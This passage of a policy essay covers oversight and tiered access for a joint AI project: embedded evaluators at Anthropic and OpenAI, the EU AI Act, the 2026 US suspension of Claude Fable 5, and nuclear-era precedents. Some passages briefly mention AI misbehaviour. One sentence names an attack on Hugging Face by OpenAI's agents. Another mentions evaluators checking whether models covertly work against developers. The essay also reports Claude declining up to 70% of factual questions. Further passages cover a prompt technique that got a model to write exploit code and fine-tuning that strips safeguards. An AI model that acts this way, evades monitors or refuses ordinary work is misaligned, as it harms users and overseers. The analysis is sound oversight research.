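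### When the overseer leaks

An inspector who can examine everything also learns how the model works and how its owner protects it. States and companies have resisted inspections for similar reasons. Belfield writes that Soviet objections blocked on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and that the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

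Thieves may also find the overseer easier to attack than the laboratory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The theft did little harm, but a similar one from an evaluator with access to an unreleased model could be serious.

Managed access lets an inspected site protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off its computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. An AI laboratory could similarly hide its training methods while showing inspectors every server that stores weights. But because the site decides what to cover, it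 could also conceal a copy of the weights.

Alternatively, inspectors can work on the host's premises, use the host's computers, and take home only their notes. This reduces the host's risk from a stolen laptop, but it also lets the host watch what the inspectors look at and guess what they suspect. Inspectors could also still disclose what they remember. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

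Tests that return only a verdict reveal the least. In arms control, researchers have built devices that measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead and show the inspector a green or red light, so she can check the warhead without learning its design. A joint project could run an agreed set of questions through the model inside a sealed machine, delete the answers and release only "pass" or "fail".

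Each verdict reveals at most one bit, so a thousand verdicts reveal at most 125 bytes. But an inspector who can choose the pass mark can find a score between 0 and 100 in only seven verdicts by halving the range each time, so the parties should fix the pass marks in advance. They also have to build the machine together, because the host could rig it to show "pass" and the inspector could hide a recorder in it. A "fail" doesn't show what went wrong, so these tests suit questions with a clear answer, such as whether a partner's version still refuses a set of dangerous requests.

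### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. The two companies' agreements are the closest working example of oversight from inside a frontier laboratory.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that companies shouldn't evaluate a laboratory if they have other significant business with it.

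The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

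Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. To limit leaks, the METR team doesn't share its work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, as Clubic reports.

Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access for evaluators, a small example of staged access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
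|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may challenge |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio to a higher level once it finishes its current review. The company therefore decides who starts at which level and who moves.

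While OpenAI was still negotiating its agreements, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe it fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the case shows that a rule against leaks can easily discourage staff from talking to an overseer.

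On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and is also due to test its monitoring. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. The work is temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

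Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what these employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

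Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

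For a joint project, the timing of this access may matter more than its breadth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because such problems arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an overseer that arrives when the project ships the final weights has missed every version saved during training.

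OpenAI's assessors study how models behave and whether the company would notice problems. None of them is responsible for tracking who holds copies of the weights, and none can stop anything. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR's main sanction is an unfavourable report. A partner government could easily copy the most useful part of these agreements by insisting that any evaluator may publish a list of what it wasn't allowed to see.

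### The European Commission's powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission oversees companies that offer general-purpose AI models and can demand documents from them. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the company's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This provision doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover inspecting them on the company's machines.

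A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The power to fine providers of these models took effect in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use it.

These powers would apply to only some joint projects. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules on models cover those on the European market. A model that allied governments built for their own intelligence services would probably not be covered. Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't remove existing copies.

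A civilian project such as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would be much more likely to come under the Act once it offered a model to the public. But the Commission helped launch EFAI, so it would be inspecting a laboratory whose success it had promoted. Independent experts could reduce this conflict of interest if someone other than the Commission chose them.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

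This oversight covers only people who keep using the project's system. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private computers, where nobody can audit them. If he is right, giving partners too little access could leave a project with less control than giving them more.

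Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, despite American export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Gomes also points to R1, a capable open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed under those export controls.

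This is good evidence that people try to get round restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions increase the overall risk, because it doesn't show how much unsupervised use there would have been without them. American authorities also broke up the smuggling network, so they detected at least some of that activity. An employee's use of a forbidden chatbot is a poor guide to what a foreign ministry would do without the weights of a frontier model.

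Gomes adds that fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards even when its weights stay with the developer, since the ten-example attack worked on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on Meta's downloadable Llama 2. But a host can screen the fine-tuning examples, keep a record and delete the altered model, none of which it can do once a partner has the weights.

He prefers to distribute weights widely and have the processors enforce the rules. That would address both sides' fears, but the FlexHEG hardware he recommends is still only a design, and he acknowledges that older processors without it are a problem.

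His argument is more persuasive for the middle course he describes, in which restrictions come with monitored and subsidised access. He expects this to keep more activity where someone can audit it, but not the activity of people determined to evade oversight. For a joint project, that means giving partners a hosted service good enough to rely on, with guarantees against sudden disconnection. A health ministry with such a service has little reason to download an open model that is perhaps four months behind and run it where no overseer has the right to inspect it.

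## How governments and laboratories grade access today

No joint project offers its partners such a service yet, but governments and laboratories already give each other different levels of access to models. In 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two models, restored it, and later asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers until US testers had examined them. These events show who could cut off whose access, and how quickly. Almost all of them involve hosted access, where the weights stay on the laboratory's machines.

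| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What it doesn't get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| American testing agreements | Models before release, often with weaker safeguards or none | A veto over releases | Each company, by voluntary agreement |
| British testing agreements | Many new models before release | A legal right to any of them | Each company, and the US government when it intervenes |
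| Project Glasswing | A hosted model with fewer safeguards than the public version | The weights | Anthropic at first; by July 2026, reportedly the US government too |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, and to its research methods until 2030 at the latest | OpenAI's consumer hardware | A contract, with an expert panel to judge one condition |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Hosted access to public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Weights and training methods | Each company, for its own models |

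### Unreleased models for American testers

The US government tests frontier models through CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of still-unreleased models.

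Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed. A tester learns little about whether a model can break into a network if the model refuses to try. CAISI therefore has a higher level of access than ordinary customers, even if it never sees the weights.

Government staff also get a version of the model that will help with an attack. Evaluators from other parts of the government may join the tests, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. An American company may accept this from its own government, but the partners in a joint project would want to know whether the host's testers also work for agencies that spy on them.

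The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If the network is cut off from the internet, someone has to install the model on it, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, so such testing could involve moving weights to a government site. NIST doesn't specify whether any company has done this for CAISI, or how the government would protect and later remove the weights.

CAISI can't block a release under these agreements, which NIST presents as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements". The public knows little about their terms. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal doesn't mean the agreements ended, but it sets a poor precedent for a joint project, whose members would need to know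 what the host's testers may do.

### One model, two levels of access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

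Much of the difference between the two levels comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. For example, Fable 5 may not help a programmer look for weaknesses in her own code, because her request resembles an attacker's.

Classifiers let a host create levels of access by training one model instead of several, and move users between levels without changing any weights. But a user who gets past the classifiers gains a higher level of access without permission. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or difficult and to detect them quickly.

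Detection requires records, and Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That data would include any foreign government's questions.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

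Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government allows a small group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
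| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government believed the method gave users of Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

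Anthropic disagreed. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that this result gave attackers nothing new, though it comes from the company whose product was offline. The test doesn't rule out extending the method to harder tasks. The government's case is hard to assess because Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence.

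Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if the government used it for every company.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

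#### Who got access back first

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the department's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government apparently worried less about giving a powerful model to a few known organisations than about releasing a safer one to the public.

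Nationality still affected access at this stage. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about its other domestic and international partners. A foreign company that had followed all the programme's rules could therefore lose access for longer than an American one.

The government also obtained promises in return for lifting the controls. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models. Anthropic also pledged to give government testers expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for research.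 Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the government had more access after the dispute than before it.

#### What the order would mean for a joint project

If the US government issued the same order to a joint project, it would bar most of the project's foreign scientists from using the model they were building, even if they worked in the host's offices. The members' agreement would be no defence unless American law gave it priority over export controls. Anthropic complied the same day even though it thought the order was a mistake, and an American host would probably do the same.

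The suspension was worldwide partly because Anthropic's systems couldn't distinguish between users in the way the order required. A project that wants to suspend one partner without cutting off the rest has to verify in advance which partner each user belongs to. Separate accounts for each government would be enough if all the members had agreed to suspend by government, but not for an order based on citizenship, because a British agency may employ Canadians.

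The members would also need to agree on what justifies a suspension. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The current proposal has four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Widely available tools can already do the same | Even experts would work much faster |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
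| Ease of use | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second prompt |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since other models could do the same. An agreed scale might have led to a quick repair instead of a suspension. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models that a high score would take off the market. Members of a joint project would have to set their own thresholds and agree on someone other than the host to do the scoring.

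### Who chooses the trusted partners

While Anthropic was negotiating over Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but, according to Gold, said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Outlook Business reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

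In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries the CNBC report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these decisions themselves. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve AI releases by private companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, says the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists require government approval, while the White House calls participation voluntary.

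Both accounts could be accurate, because the official denied approving releases, whereas CNBC's sources described who gets access. A company might be free to release a model and still need the government's consent for its list of early users. The government had, however, approved access only weeks earlier. It chose which organisations could have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

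Those June approvals were part of a binding export order, while the July arrangement is supposedly voluntary. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's newest models offline in one evening has good reason to agree to its next request.

#### Unpublished rules

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 suspension. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* describes the order's approach as voluntary testing for cybersecurity. The White House finalised a framework for these tests in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

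Keeping the AI review framework secret favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know which models the review covers. Stan also reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

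Foreign governments face the same problem. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty in the United States too, over the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to advanced models before the public.

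Kembery and Reed's proposal for access policies depends on publishing in advance the conditions for gaining and losing access. The American system does roughly the opposite. A partner that doesn't know the conditions can't tell whether it is about to break one, and if it loses access, it can't show that it met them.

On 3 December, administration officials met six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines may improve the companies' control over their models, but they don't settle who may become a trusted partner or what an allied government can expect.

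### Britain's place in the queue

Britain has no major AI developer, but AISI has become one of the main testers of other countries' models. Companies give it access before release under voluntary agreements. For example, AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

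Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

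A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the United States and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The American reason makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since each additional user adds another way for it to leak. But Britain uses much of the same software, and while it waits for access, its testers can't find out which British systems the model could break into. Washington decides how long that wait lasts. The policy may be newer or looser than the official suggested, because only weeks earlier AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, though American testers may have seen that model first.

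#### The October reversal

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a reversal by Washington. The Telegraph, which first reported the change, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan attributed the change to a summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

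The announcement does not make clear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. Narayan didn't list every model that AISI was testing, and the one he named comes from Google, whereas Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. When reporters asked how long the new access would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

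AISI gives Britain something to offer in return. It is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its results help the companies find dangerous behaviour before their customers do. Britain's agreements with the companies gave it no way to challenge the American request, but AISI's usefulness to them may explain why it regained access within weeks. An ally without similar expertise would have had less to bargain with.

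### Models and methods in the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

Microsoft has a stronger position than AISI because it has a contract with OpenAI. It is a major investor in the company and has long run OpenAI's models in its own data centres. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced a revised agreement that separates rights to the models from rights to the methods behind them.

| What OpenAI has made | How long Microsoft has rights to it |
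|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches AGI |
| Research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models | Through 2030, or until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that happens sooner |
| Consumer hardware | No rights |

The research category also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. It excludes weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these when its access to research ends.

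Most proposals for joint government projects would withhold the weights but expect the partners' scientists to learn some of the methods. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, Microsoft's access to the methods ends before its access to the models, probably because the companies compete as well as cooperate. Microsoft needs the finished models for its products, but OpenAI's methods would help it build a rival to OpenAI's next model.

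The deadline for methods may be hard to enforce because Microsoft's engineers can't unlearn them. A court could stop Microsoft from using a particular document but would struggle to decide which ideas in a new Microsoft model came from OpenAI.

Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before the panel has verified AGI, the agreement also limits the computing power for its models. The companies described these limits as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they restrict future projects more than current ones.

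Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's rights to models and products still run through 2032 but are no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now offer its products through other cloud companies, which makes it less dependent on one host.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the closest working example of two large organisations sharing weights, but it offers little guidance on how to protect weights from a partner. The public announcement doesn't cover who can copy the files inside Microsoft or what happens to them after 2032. The two companies are also subject to the same courts and have close financial ties, which might not be true of two governments.

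### Competitors that test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic compete more directly, and they have shared less. In early summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used ordinary hosted access, but each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

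Even this limited access produced useful findings. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual reliability, which reduced their false claims but also made them less helpful. A company that tests only its own models may not notice such differences.

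One company in the exchange also withdrew part of the other's access. On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of the terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests.

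Anthropic thus moved a competitor to a lower level of access instead of excluding it, and a joint project might do the same with a partner that misused the model. The lower level is hard to police, however, because a safety test and a product test may consist of the same questions. A company that compares the coding skills of a rival's model with those of its own can use the results to decide what to improve next. Anthropic also made the accusation, judged it and benefited from the outcome, which the members of a joint project would be unlikely to accept from a host.

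### If the partners had held copies

In every case where someone lost access in 2025 and 2026, the weights had stayed with the provider, so revocation was quick. The US government made Anthropic suspend two models worldwide with one letter, and Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access without needing anyone's consent.

If a German agency had held its own copy of Mythos 5, the order would have stopped updates, but the agency could have kept using the model for cyber-defence throughout the 19 days.

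The cost of losing hosted access depends heavily on what the partner does with it. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, or roughly 120 days:

| Interruption | Length | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from the order to its return | 19 days | About one-sixth |
| AISI, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement | 41 days | About one-third |

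A company that used Fable 5 to write software could switch to an older model and lose some productivity. Losing a sixth of the available time is more serious for a team trying to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. AISI's delay mattered for a different reason. A test before release can lead to changes in a model's safeguards before the public uses it, whereas approved partners were already using Mythos 5.1.

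A signed promise of continuous access might have helped the users of Fable 5 claim compensation, but it would not have restored their access. Only a machine or a copy outside the host government's reach could have done that. No public case shows how a laboratory or government would recover weights from a foreign partner after a serious dispute. Microsoft's arrangement doesn't show this because its rights have not yet expired, and the one at Los Alamos doesn't because the supplier's own government holds the model.

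## What earlier joint weapons and enrichment projects show

Governments have shared weapons and enrichment technology since the Second World War, and have experienced thefts, broken promises and expulsions that no joint AI project has yet faced. The closest parallels are the wartime atomic bomb project, the European enrichment company URENCO, and the Joint Strike Fighter, which Belfield uses as a model for an allied AI project.

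### The wartime atomic bomb

Britain began designing an atomic bomb in 1941, under the code name Tube Alloys, but the United States soon had far more money and industry behind its own programme. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine the two on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), sets out different levels of exchange:

| Subject | What the two countries would share |
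|---|---|
| All sections of the project | Everything, but only among members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers |
| Research and development | Everything, between people working on the same section |
| Design, construction and operation of large plants | Whatever the committee approved, case by case |
| Industrial and commercial benefits after the war | Whatever terms the US president chose |

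Neither country could pass information to anyone else without the other's consent. The committee also settled disputes about what the agreement meant. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, so the United States held half the seats on the body that would judge American conduct.

Under the rule on large plants, the United States withheld the information Britain most lacked. British scientists helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, but the United States kept nearly all of them away from Hanford, where it made the plutonium.

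#### Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis and taken British citizenship, was already a Soviet spy when he went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943. He worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he studied how to compress a ball of plutonium with explosives. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb.

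Fuchs's job gave him access to the bomb's design, so he could pass it on without breaching any compartment. The compartments did limit what else he could pass on, since he knew much less about Hanford's reactors than about the bomb.

In September 1944, a month after the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos, Roosevelt and Churchill called for enquiries into a different physicist, Niels Bohr, to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*. Bohr, a Dane, had openly argued for telling the Soviet Union about the project.

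Excluding Britain would have kept out the most important known spy, but it would not have stopped the leak, because the Soviet Union also had American sources. Belfield lists the Rosenbergs, the Greenglasses and the Cohens. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two.

#### The American cut-off

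In the 1944 document, the president also promised Britain "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, until both countries agreed to end it. Congress didn't know about this promise, and American officials had misfiled their copy. In August 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. The president had died by then, and Britain had no way to enforce his promise against an American law.

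The cut-off came too late to stop Fuchs, who had handed over the bomb design the year before. He was working at Britain's own atomic laboratory when he confessed in 1950, and his exposure damaged British efforts to restore the exchange.

The Act slowed Britain down. The scientists who came home from Los Alamos remembered much about the bomb, but Britain had to design its own reactors and build its own plants. It tested a bomb in October 1952, six years after the Act and three years after the Soviet Union. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later, and Britain took another five years to test one.

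In July 1958, the United States and Britain signed an agreement that let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information again. Britain had by then built both fission and hydrogen bombs, so the United States had less to protect by excluding it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the United States more eager to pool research with its allies. The earlier restriction on sharing had delayed Britain for several years and had not kept the secret from the Soviet Union.

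### URENCO and Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together using gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving a little more of the useful uranium-235 near the middle. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of machines. The same machines can produce fuel for power stations or, with more passes, material for bombs.

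The three governments pooled their centrifuge research, and all three had to agree before anyone transferred the technology to another country. Each partner was therefore close to having a full copy of the technology, and the restrictions were mainly aimed at outsiders. But the partners' companies also used subcontractors.

One of these was FDO, a laboratory in Amsterdam that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1972 it hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. His clearance didn't cover the most sensitive work, but in late 1974 FDO sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for 16 days to help translate German reports on an advanced centrifuge. By then he had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, after India's nuclear test that May.

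Dutch officials became suspicious in 1975, and FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and equally useful knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan bought components from some of those companies and was producing weapons-grade uranium in the 1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

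The limits on Khan's access failed because his employer ignored them when it needed a translator. Stopping the Dutch company from sharing with its partners wouldn't have helped, since Khan worked for that company's own subcontractor. A joint AI project could easily make the same mistake as Khan's employer, for example by giving a researcher cleared only for test results temporary access to training code because a colleague is ill and a deadline is close.

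#### Selling the machine without the technology

URENCO now expands abroad under a more restrictive arrangement, known in the industry as a "black box". A company it owns jointly with the French nuclear firm Orano makes the centrifuges and supplies them as sealed units to plants in New Mexico and France. Operators can feed in gas and collect the enriched product, but they are not allowed to learn how to build a centrifuge.

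Sealed centrifuges at a partner's enrichment plant are the closest industrial precedent for a sealed AI machine on a partner's site. Centrifuges are easier to keep sealed than AI servers, because they can spin for more than ten years without anyone opening them, and an operator can leave a failed one in place and run the plant with the rest.

The New Mexico and French plants don't show that the seal would stop a determined government. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and enrichment programmes, so they had little reason to try to break it. Russia's sale of centrifuge plants to China from the 1990s was a harder test. China later built its own centrifuges, but it isn't clear from public records how much it learned from the Russian ones.

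A black box also protects only the design. The owner of a sealed centrifuge could still try to make bomb material with it, so enrichment plants need inspectors as well as seals. Sealing an AI machine can likewise hide the weights from a partner without preventing that partner from using the model for a forbidden purpose.

### The Joint Strike Fighter

The United States develops the Joint Strike Fighter (F-35) with a group of allies. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), by GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, describes three levels of partner. Britain, the only Level I partner, committed about $2 billion to the development phase and received ten posts in the programme office and a say in the aircraft's requirements. Italy and the Netherlands joined at Level II. The five Level III partners (Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada) each committed $125–175 million in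 money and other contributions. Each had one post and no direct vote on requirements.

Partners that paid more gained much more influence than information. GAO found that partners' staff in the programme office had equal access to most information, whatever their country's level of contribution. They used a shared database of unclassified documents, but only Americans could open parts of it. An AI project could copy this by giving a large contributor more votes but no closer access to the weights.

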